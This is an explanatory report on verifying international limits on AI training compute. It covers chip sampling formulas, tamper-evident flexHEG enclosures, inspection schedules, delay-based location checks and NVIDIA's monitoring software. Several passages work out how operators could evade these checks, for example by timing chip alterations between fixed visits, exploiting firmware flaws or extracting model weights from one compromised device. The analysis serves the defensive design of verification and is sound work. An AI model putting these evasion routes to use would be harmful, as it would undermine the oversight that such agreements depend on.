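For a 95% detection probability, inspectors need roughly 3/(qd) samples, where qd is the fraction of chips altered multiplied by the probability that inspecting an altered chip reveals the tampering. The formula treats each choice as independent, so it slightly overestimates the number of samples needed when the operator has few chips. If an operator has altered 10 of its 1,000 chips, inspectors who always detect an altered chip when they examine it need about 260 samples instead of 300, because they don't examine the same chip twice.

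Shavit's formula has the same structure, except that the chance of finding a snapshot replaces d. It does not separately account for inspectors who overlook tampering. If an operator has altered its chips to log nothing, and inspectors recognize only 10% of the altered chips, his worldwide estimate rises from 232,000 samples a year to more than 2 million, and from 232 inspectors to more than 2,000.

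A verifier may have to choose between quick checks and thorough ones. The number of chips it must sample is inversely proportional to the check's sensitivity, d, so a check that is ten times as sensitive is worth using if it costs less than ten times as much per chip.

Examining more chips makes up for low sensitivity only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent from one chip to the next. If they recognize only 10% of altered chips because the damage is faint, they can compensate by examining ten times as many. But suppose the operator's method of tampering has a 90% chance of being invisible to their instruments. If it is, they will miss it on every chip, so the probability of detection can't exceed 10% even if they examine the entire stock. Using several methods of examination would help more than a larger sample.

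Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If one in 1,000 untouched chips looks altered, 232,000 inspections would produce about 232 false alarms a year.

### Choosing which chips to examine

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips in 20 halls of 5,000 and has altered 1,000 of the chips. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random from the whole registry, and their test never misses an altered chip, they have a 95% chance of finding one, wherever the operator has put them. To save time, they might instead visit three halls at random and examine 100 chips in each. This works equally well if the operator has spread the altered chips evenly. But if all of them are in one hall, the inspectors have only a 15% chance of visiting it.

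*Stratified sampling* solves this problem. Inspectors divide the stock into groups, such as halls, and take some chips from each. If they examine 15 chips in each of the 20 halls, they again examine 300 in total and have a 96% chance of finding tampering that the operator has concentrated in one hall. Travel is less of an obstacle if operators send the chips to a neutral site.

Some data centers are so large that inspectors would need a substantial sample from each. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Shavit's run of 115,000 H100-days would occupy only 0.5% of the site for a month. If the site consisted of H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 480 of them a month for a 90% chance of detection. The operator could also finish the run in less than four hours by using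 the entire site at full speed. Inspectors could still find the snapshots afterward, but the operator would already have the model.

In *risk-based sampling*, inspectors take more chips from places where they think tampering is more likely, such as a data center close to a chip laboratory. Suppose they consider 10,000 of the 100,000 chips suspicious and take 200 of their 300 samples from that group. If the operator has altered 1,000 chips in that group, inspectors will almost certainly find at least one. But if the operator alters 1,000 of the other 90,000 chips instead, the remaining 100 samples give only a 67% chance of finding one. An operator that knows or guesses the plan will choose the less closely inspected group. Risk-based sampling is most useful when the risk depends on something the operator can't easily change, and inspectors should not leave any group out.

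Operators can also work together. If ten operators, each with 100,000 chips, contribute 380 chips apiece to a run, an inspector who takes 62 samples from one of them has a 20% chance of finding the run, compared with 90% if a single operator had supplied all the chips. Shavit thinks this is a particular concern between states, because a government could force several companies to take part. He suggests that an international verifier treat all operators as one and sample from their combined stock. In this example, inspectors would have to take about 630 samples a month from the million chips.

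A developer using chips from several owners would not look unusual. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A registry that lists only owners would therefore not show who is using the chips.

### Why sampling misses a single altered chip

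If an operator alters only one of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to examine 95,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

A laboratory could use a single chip to find a software flaw that affects all the others, even though one chip is not enough to train a large model. If many chips shared a signing key, a laboratory that extracted it from one could fake reports from the rest. Giving each chip its own key prevents this, but doesn't help against a software flaw. The operator could also do the laboratory work on a chip it has reported as broken. Shavit would have the verifier investigate if an operator lost many chips, but losing one or two would probably not attract attention.

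Sampling is suited to detecting violations that require many altered chips. Shavit does not claim that his proposal would detect small training runs, or stop people from running an already trained forbidden model on consumer hardware.

### The number of inspections in 2026

Shavit's worldwide estimate assumed chips with the combined computing power of 30 million H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, taken from Epoch AI. Epoch AI usually measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations. In a separate analysis, it also puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s.

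Epoch AI's sales estimates happen to add up to a similar number of physical chips, about 20.7 million sold between 2022 and late 2025. Many are slower than an H100, while NVIDIA's newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast.

With 20.2 million H100s, and otherwise the same assumptions as before, Shavit's formula gives the following results for the whole world:

| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 30 days | Samples per year | Inspectors |
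|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 1,540,000 | 1,540 |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 1,500 | 2 |

The choice of limit thus matters far more than the exact number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would forbid training runs above a certain size. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations and the two most permissive at 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors could find a run of that size by sampling about 250 chips a month worldwide.

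The table assumes that the violator uses chips of average speed, but a violator would do better to use the fastest. With about 1,500 B200s, it could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 30 days. To find one of these among 20.7 million chips of all kinds, inspectors would need about 400,000 samples a year instead of 154,000. Stratified sampling would help here too. By late 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 2.5 million B200s and similarly fast B300s. If inspectors treated these as a separate group, they could detect the run with about 49,000 samples a year from that group.

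Inspectors must also take more samples every year if the limit stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, so does the number of samples. Better training methods add to the problem because developers need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model, so the verifier may have to lower the limit. Shavit anticipated both trends and argued that the most worrying runs may be those near the frontier, which inspectors could still find with few samples.

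### Chips that are not in the registry

Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so an operator with enough undeclared chips can use them for a forbidden run and leave every declared chip untouched.

A reliable production record would at least show how many chips are missing. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has one already. Manufacturers commonly burn an identifier into each chip, and this identifier can record which silicon wafer the chip came from and its position on the wafer. An inspector can read the identifier through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. To change it to another valid number, an attacker would have to open the package and rebuild some of the circuitry.

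An insider might still delete entries from the manufacturer's database. nacicankaya therefore proposes that TSMC combine all the identifiers into a single hash and publish it each time it adds a batch. Altering or removing an entry later would change the hash, and the identifiers could stay secret. The method protects the record of which chips TSMC made, but it doesn't show where they went.

Estimates from public information are too imprecise to replace such a record. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

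Some of the missing chips may have been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 NVIDIA A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite US export controls. Even a small fraction of these would be enough for a run of 10^25 operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips come under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Shavit's sampling belongs to the first task. They expect the third to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings:

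- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of power. It needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see.
- A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.
- A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive outward features.

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single test, in which a program examined satellite images. It recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the test didn't include operators who were trying to hide. When operators do try to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a site with 10,000 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 12 days and a run of 10^26 in about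 four months.

Researchers are getting better at finding data centers that aren't hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites with 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *Methodology*, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and warns that the many smaller ones could together hold a significant amount of capacity.

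A verifier also could not monitor some of the chips it knows about. Shavit notes that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that the verifier would have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modeling, until it can reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Inspectors cannot expect to detect a training run small enough to be done entirely on these chips and the hidden ones. If all new chips enter the registry, the unmonitored share will shrink as the total stock grows. But the unmonitored chips will still be able to do as much computing as before, so they could still be used to violate an agreement with a low enough limit.

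## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: how long a chip must resist

Inspectors can use Shavit's formula to calculate how many chips to examine. The formula doesn't cover how hard those chips must be to alter, which depends on how often inspectors visit and what changes the operator could complete between visits.

The most detailed design for a chip that only has to resist tampering for a limited time is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originally imagined a device so secure that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that nobody could justify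 that much trust in a technology before it had seen wide use. It expects early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations.

### The enclosure and its key

In the flexHEG design, an AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can record what the AI chip does and sign statements about it. For example, it could confirm that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact total. The design is open source so that rival states can check it for hidden functions.

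The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. It can require new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if the operator does not install it.

The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes how the enclosure could detect an intrusion. A fine mesh of conductors runs through the enclosure's walls, and the mesh's electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors working if the operator cuts the power. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key.

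The intrusion then leaves a sign that the operator can't remove by repairing the enclosure. A verifier with a list of the chips' public keys can test any chip by having it sign a new message, which a chip that has lost its key can't do. The operator can't restore the key unless somebody kept a copy. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send a signed "all OK" signal and that the verifier investigate any chip that misses one. The verifier may then learn of the intrusion within hours instead of at the next inspection.

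A chip without its key can still compute. Petrie and Aarne consider this acceptable if the purpose is only to verify what operators have done, because an operator that can no longer prove its compliance will attract attention. If the chip is meant to enforce rules in the future, the enclosure must also disable it. The enclosure could discharge capacitors into the chip, a method engineers could add to existing designs. It could also use *antifuses*, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, but engineers would have to build these into the chip from the start.

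All of this works only if the sensors detect the intrusion. If an operator evades them, the altered chip still signs "all OK", and inspectors would have to find the physical damage themselves.

### Doubts about the enclosure

The designers do not expect the enclosure to stop a determined state. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024) that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. They also found it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost an attacker, the figure that matters most for an attack on thousands of chips.

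The best evidence comes from small security devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four on the market with the highest rating under the main American standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. But the makers publish little about their defenses, and the devices are not built to handle the heat of an AI chip. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the walls of its enclosure without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

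A state that helps design the enclosure might also plant a weakness in it, such as a vulnerability to a certain type of laser. Engineers can check software and circuit designs with mathematical proofs, but such proofs are much less suited to physical defenses. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that rival blocs could each build an enclosure and put one inside the other. Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard for the other bloc to open.

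Petrie and Aarne's development plan therefore starts with something easier, a tamper-evident enclosure that data centers could add to existing chips within one to three years, using seals, locks and cameras. They acknowledge that people have defeated some of the seals used in arms control, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's chips without anyone noticing.

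### Oversight from the factory to the data center

Inspections of chips in use would achieve little if the chips left the factory with a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of the major blocs in the factories, locking some of the machines so that they can only make the approved design, and having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Testers would then thoroughly examine a small random sample of finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000. They would try to break into the enclosure to see whether the attempt disables the chip, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design.

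If n devices have a backdoor and testers sample a fraction p of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 1,000 bad devices this is 63%. A footnote by Aarne and Petrie gives the right figure but mislabels the formula as the chance that testers pick none of them. Other batch sizes give these results:

| Devices with a backdoor | Chance that testers pick at least one |
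|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 20,000 | almost 100% |

Testers must also recognize the backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest testers might save money by taking detailed images of only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged one in ten, and the backdoor were visible only in the images, their chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 backdoored devices would fall from 63% to 10%.

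Allocating devices to customers at random makes a batch of backdoored devices less useful. A customer that buys a tenth of the output will get only about a tenth of the backdoored devices, so for it to obtain 20,000 of them, someone would have to get about 200,000 past the testers.

After the sale, a registry and random inspections would keep track of the devices, much as in Shavit's proposal. The registry would also cover unprotected AI chips, data centers, chip factories and some of the machines used in them. Aarne and Petrie add several measures that make it harder to work on a chip unnoticed:

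- Each device logs when it is switched on and off, and the owner has to explain any time it was off.
- Owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so they can't keep them for experiments.
- Cameras installed by a trusted party watch the chips between inspections.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal, in which inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips. It also rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center as achievable within two years. But suitable cameras may be hard to obtain. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the tamper-proof models that the IAEA uses are not commercially available. The report identifies an ordinary security camera that seems suitable, but could not confirm that its recordings include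 the time and place.

### From preparation to response

An operator that wants to use protected chips for a forbidden training run must first learn how to alter them. It can practice on spare chips for years without inspectors noticing, so the verifier should assume, as the IAEA does, that this preparation is already complete. Aarne and Petrie propose giving independent researchers randomly selected devices to attack, so that they might find a weakness before the operator does.

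The operator then has to alter enough chips for the run, and the time this takes is called the time to tamper. According to Petrie and Aarne, it depends on how often an alteration succeeds, how much equipment the operator has, and how much time and money each chip takes. Failed attempts also leave evidence. If one attempt in five erases the chip's key, an operator that needs 20,000 working chips will end up with another 5,000 that can no longer sign.

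Next comes the forbidden computation. At some point inspectors discover the altered chips, and the verifier needs time to confirm the finding and act on it. If the operator starts just after an inspection, the verifier can stop the run before it ends only if

time to tamper + length of the run > inspection interval + time to respond.

This assumes that the next inspection finds the tampering and that the run can't start until all the chips are ready. Making chips harder to tamper with increases the left side, while more frequent inspections and faster decisions reduce the right side.

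### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and needs 20,000 of them for a forbidden run of 60 days. Inspectors come every 90 days and examine 100 randomly chosen chips. The operator begins altering chips immediately after a visit. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the speed of alteration:

| | 200 chips altered per day | 4,000 chips altered per day |
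|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 chips ready | day 100 | day 5 |
| Run finished | day 160 | day 65 |
| Share of chips altered at the visit on day 90 | 18% | 20% |
| Chance of discovery on day 90 if inspectors recognize every altered chip | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Chance of discovery on day 90 if they recognize 10% of altered chips | 84% | 87% |

Inspectors are almost equally likely to discover either operator on day 90, but by then the fast one has had its model for 25 days, while the slow one has not started its run. Examining more chips would not help, because the sample is already large enough and the inspection comes too late.

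Altering the chips must take long enough for inspectors to stop the run before it finishes. If the verifier needs 30 days to confirm the violation and stop it, the run must still be going on day 120. Since the run lasts 60 days, the operator must need at least 60 days to alter the chips, which limits it to about 330 a day. If it can put each chip to work as soon as it is ready, the limit is about 170 a day.

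A laboratory with 50 machines that run day and night, each taking eight hours per chip, could alter 150 chips a day. In this example, eight hours would be enough resistance. If the technicians cut the time to one hour, they could alter 1,200 chips a day and the safeguard would be too weak. The chip does not have to be impossible to alter, but the verifier has to know roughly how long altering it takes. This is the cost per device that Petrie and Aarne found difficult to estimate.

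Larger enclosures are quicker to develop, but altering one yields more chips. A single enclosure could hold a rack of 72 chips under one guarantee processor. If the laboratory could alter 150 of these racks a day, it would have 20,000 chips in less than two days. Petrie and Aarne list this as a disadvantage of large enclosures, along with the difficulty of repairing a failed chip without opening the box.

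Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes the opposite approach, spreading thousands of security circuits across the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging neighboring circuits. This could make each chip much slower to alter, although Ansari points out that the security circuits are exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

### Fixed and random visits

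The fast operator in the example succeeds because it knows when the inspectors will return. Suppose they instead come at completely random times, on average once every 90 days. The chance of at least one visit during the 65 days that the fast operator needs is

1 − e^(−65/90) ≈ 51%.

If inspectors recognize only 10% of altered chips, the chance that they discover the violation in time falls to about 46%. That may still deter an operator that badly wants to look compliant. Under the fixed schedule, such an operator had no reason to worry until it had the model.

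Random visits work less well against the slow operator, which needs 160 days, because there is a 17% chance that no inspector comes in that time. With fixed visits, inspectors who could recognize altered chips were almost certain to catch the operator on day 90. Unlike a random schedule, a fixed one limits the gap between visits. The verifier could get both advantages by adding random visits to the fixed ones, but it would have to pay for more inspections.

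The operator could exploit a schedule of one visit on a random day of each quarter. If inspectors come in the first 25 days of a quarter, the operator knows that it has at least 65 days before the next visit. This would happen in 28% of quarters, or about once a year, so the operator could wait for one of these gaps before tampering with a chip.

In this example, inspectors would do better to visit more often and examine fewer chips each time. If they come every 15 days and examine 17 chips, they check about as many chips per quarter as before. If they can recognize altered chips, they have a 98% chance of discovering the fast operator on day 15, 50 days before its run ends, and a 96% chance of discovering the slow operator by day 45. If they recognize only 10% of altered chips, they still have a 75% chance of discovering the fast operator before it finishes.

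Avenhaus and Krieger reached a different result for stored nuclear fuel, where one thorough visit took the least work. There the operator had to break only one seal, so inspectors needed a large sample to find it. With a fifth of the chips altered, a small sample is enough, and arriving early matters more. Frequent visits cost more in travel, so they are most practical at large data centers where inspectors could be stationed permanently.

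### An attack on every chip at once

A flaw in the firmware could let an operator take over all its chips within hours, without opening any enclosures. The time to tamper would then be close to zero. Aarne and Petrie say such a flaw is difficult to rule out.

A software update could fix the flaw, but only once someone on the verifier's side knew about it. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could then ignore the update until its current license expired. With three-month licenses, the 60-day run in the example could finish with a month left on the license. Shorter licenses would prevent this but give honest operators more work. They would not help if the flaw let the operator bypass the license check.

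A better defense is to make a software attack insufficient on its own. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing several independent measurements of what a chip does, including its power consumption, which is hard to falsify without altering the hardware. An operator that had taken over the firmware would still have to tamper with the power sensors one by one, which would again give inspectors time to find the damage. Another option is to have guarantee processors from different manufacturers check each other's results. This protects against a backdoor in one of them, but if they all run the same faulty software, they will all produce the same wrong result.

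A sudden attack on the whole fleet is especially dangerous if the chips enforce rules as well as report how they are used. One state could remove the restrictions on its own chips while its rival's chips remained restricted. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because the rival could abandon the rules as soon as it discovered the violation.

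### A violation that needs only one chip

An operator may also want to remove a trained model from the protected chips. In a flexHEG system, the weights could leave a device only in encrypted form, so that only approved devices could use them. This would let a developer share a model abroad without losing control of it. But according to Aarne and Petrie, an attacker may need to compromise only one approved device to extract the model, because each must be able to decrypt the model to run it.

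Random inspections are of little use here, since a sample will almost certainly miss a single altered chip. Even if inspectors find it, they can't take back the weights, which the operator can copy long before the next visit. The enclosure therefore has to erase its secrets on the first attempt, before the attacker can reach them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids the problem by aiming only to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

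The verifier can make such a theft harder by allowing the model to run on only a few hundred devices. Inspectors could then examine all of them instead of a sample. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends this kind of thorough check, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, for critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. Frequent "all OK" signals from each device would also help, because other devices could stop sending data to one that had gone silent.

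If the theft succeeds anyway, the operator still needs chips without safeguards to run the model. Aarne and Petrie expect that some such chips, including gaming hardware, will always be available. A few may be enough, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

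## Location check-ins for AI chips: what a missed or odd signal shows

The "all OK" signals in the flexHEG design would come from an enclosure that engineers still have to develop. Existing AI chips can send a simpler check-in, a signed reply. The delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Governments mainly want these replies to catch smugglers. But if a chip has to reply every day, it will also be harder for an operator to remove and alter it unnoticed, and a missed or odd reply may give inspectors a reason to come before their next scheduled visit.

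### How the reply limits distance

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come in that time.

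No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signal's round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t km away. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the limit falls to about 100 × t km. A verifier that suspects the operator of using a faster connection, such as a radio link, should use the 150 × t km limit.

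The operator can't record the answer in advance because the number is new each time. Another device near the server can't answer for the chip unless it has the chip's key. Without the key, it would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the answer. The operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up beyond the physical limit, so a fast reply can rule out that the chip is farther away than the reply time allows. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains this in its account of a demonstration on H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank report, describes the method as hard to fool, though less precise than GPS.

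Suppose an operator says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the verifier has a server in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The verifier can therefore accept fairly slow replies and still be sure the chip is not in Shenzhen.

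A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The online proposal *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* identifies congestion as a cause of false alarms. Congestion only adds delay, so the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. If one challenge in ten gets through without much delay, 50 challenges have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one good measurement. The verifier should spread them over several hours, since congestion can last for a while.

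The chip also needs time to sign. If this takes 3 milliseconds, the calculated limit grows by 450 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator that found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the calculated limit.

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show whether a chip is in its data center or in a laboratory across town. An operator could therefore take the chip to a nearby laboratory and alter it without failing the distance test.

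### CSET's comparison of methods

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET report that Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared five ways to find out where an exported chip is:

- Inspectors visit the chip.
- The owner mails the chip in for inspection.
- The owner shows the chip on video.
- The owner's inventory software reports it.
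- The chip's location is estimated from GPS, from the networks it connects to, or from the delay of its replies.

CSET judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. It still recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets the criteria.

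The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips location check-ins and physical inspections would each detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform check-ins in any scenario. This is plausible because another check-in costs almost nothing once the system is running, while an inspector has to travel. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

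The number of scenarios reflects how widely the researchers varied their assumptions, but it adds no evidence about how smugglers would respond to the checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smuggling, though nobody can know how much. Feldgoise also said that delay measurements have serious limitations.

The comparison is also limited as a way to detect tampering because it counts only chips that have left their permitted location. It would miss a chip that an operator altered and returned to the same rack. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A foreign customer could rent the chip over the internet without changing its delay, and a forbidden training run on unaltered chips in the declared building would pass every location check.

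### What NVIDIA's monitoring software does

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that collects regular reports from chips. Customers can choose to install it in their data centers, mainly to find faults and save energy. It became generally available in 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence.

The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on the computers that contain the chips. It sends data on power, temperature, use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. The agent can read this information but can't change how a chip works. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, the agent checks the machines every 30 seconds, collects data every two minutes, and updates its inventory every five minutes.

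The software's integrity check is more useful for detecting tampering. According to NVIDIA, the agent requests measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with its own key. A separate NVIDIA service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or on demand, and works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without this check.

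The software can also estimate location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that it does so from communication delays, about as accurately as a lookup of the machine's internet address. The dashboard displays site names as the agent sends them, according to NVIDIA's documentation, so an auditor should treat them as the customer's own labels and not as measurements.

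NVIDIA has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

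The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. That share will grow, but the operator still runs the computers where the agent is installed. An auditor would do better to get the integrity check results directly from NVIDIA than to accept a report the operator has downloaded.

### Four kinds of signal

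A verifier that receives regular check-ins can look for four kinds of anomaly:

| Signal | Possible violation | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The chip doesn't reply | The operator has moved it, opened it or taken it offline for secret work | Power cut, repair, network failure or broken chip |
| The firmware measurement is wrong | The operator has installed altered firmware | Late update, or an error in the list of approved versions |
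| The delay has changed | The operator has moved the chip or is relaying its replies | Congestion or a new network route |
| One identity replies from two places | Someone has copied the chip's key | Two chips received the same key by mistake, or an error in the registry |

A missed reply is the most common of these signals and the hardest to interpret, but the pattern of missed replies can help. If all 5,000 chips in a hall stop replying in the same second, the likely cause is a power or network failure, and the verifier can ask for the electricity company's records. A pattern in which a few chips from every hall stop replying each night and resume in the morning is harder to explain.

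A wrong firmware measurement is more specific because the verifier can see which component differs. A correct measurement shows only that the measured firmware matched the approved version at that moment. The operator may still have exploited a flaw in the approved version, or altered a part of the chip that the measurement doesn't cover.

A change in delay is hard to interpret unless the verifier knows the chip's normal delay. Inspectors could confirm where a chip is and record how quickly it answers several servers. If its fastest replies to all of them later slow by different amounts, the chip may have moved. If the delay changes on only one route, the network is a more likely cause.

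The strongest evidence comes from one chip identity appearing in two places. If servers in Singapore and Frankfurt challenge the same chip at the same moment and both receive valid replies within 5 milliseconds, two devices must hold the key, since one chip can't be within 750 km of both cities. But the operator can avoid producing duplicate replies by letting only one device answer, so their absence doesn't prove that the key hasn't been copied.

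### Choosing a grace period

The *grace period* is how long the verifier waits for a missing chip before it investigates. Suppose an honest operator has 100,000 chips, each of which goes offline about once a year. In 98% of cases the cause is minor, and the chip returns after 12 hours on average. In the other 2% the chip has failed, and replacing it takes 20 days on average. If the length of each kind of outage varies randomly around its average, following an exponential distribution, the verifier can expect these false alarms:

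| Grace period | False alarms per year | Work 20,000 silent chips could do before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 52,000 | 6,700 H100-days |
| 1 day | 15,000 | 20,000 H100-days |
| 3 days | 2,000 | 60,000 H100-days |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 140,000 H100-days |
| 14 days | 1,000 | 280,000 H100-days |

The figures are invented, but they show why extending the grace period eventually stops helping. Going from one day to three removes most false alarms, because nearly all the minor outages have ended by then, but going to seven removes few more, because the remaining false alarms come from broken chips. A seven-day grace period also gives a dishonest operator enough time to finish the run of 115,000 H100-days from Shavit's example, which 20,000 H100s could complete in less than six days. The verifier should instead keep the grace period short and have operators report broken chips and hand them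 over, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

Even a short grace period can be too long to catch tampering. If a laboratory needs eight hours to alter a chip and the grace period is a day, every chip can be back in its rack before the alarm goes off. A grace period of less than eight hours would give the verifier more than 140 false alarms a day.

It can avoid this by also watching the total number of chips offline. In the example, about 274 chips go offline on an average day, and if the outages are independent, that number will usually vary by about 17. An operator that alters 200 chips a day raises it to about 474, which stands out even if each absence is short. An operator that alters 20 a day would not stand out on any single day. Over 30 days, however, it would add 600 outages to an expected 8,200, a number that normally varies by only about 90. At that rate, altering 20,000 chips would take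 almost three years.

One failed switch can disconnect many chips, so the number of missed check-ins will normally vary more than it would if outages were independent. How well missed check-ins reveal tampering depends on how often chips fail for innocent reasons and how much the verifier knows about those failures.

### Making silence costly with an operating license

If chips keep working after they stop replying to check-ins, an operator can disconnect them, keep using them and accept the investigation. An operating license prevents this if the verifier renews it only after a satisfactory check-in and the operator can't bypass it. IAPS expects that regulators could one day use on-chip safeguards to lock or slow down chips that are in the wrong place.

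The license can outlast the grace period. For example, a chip could receive a new five-day license every day. If it misses a check-in, the verifier can start asking questions after one day, while an honest operator has about four more days to repair its network before the chip stops. In the earlier example, only about four of the 98,000 minor outages a year would last longer than five days. The verifier could also provide a way to renew licenses by hand in case a damaged cable cuts off a whole site.

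If 20,000 chips disappear just after renewing five-day licenses, they can do at most 100,000 H100-days of work before they stop, slightly less than Shavit's run needs. With 14-day licenses they could do 280,000, more than twice what the run needs. Holding an operator with more chips to the same limit would require a shorter license, or one that limits the amount of computing instead of the time.

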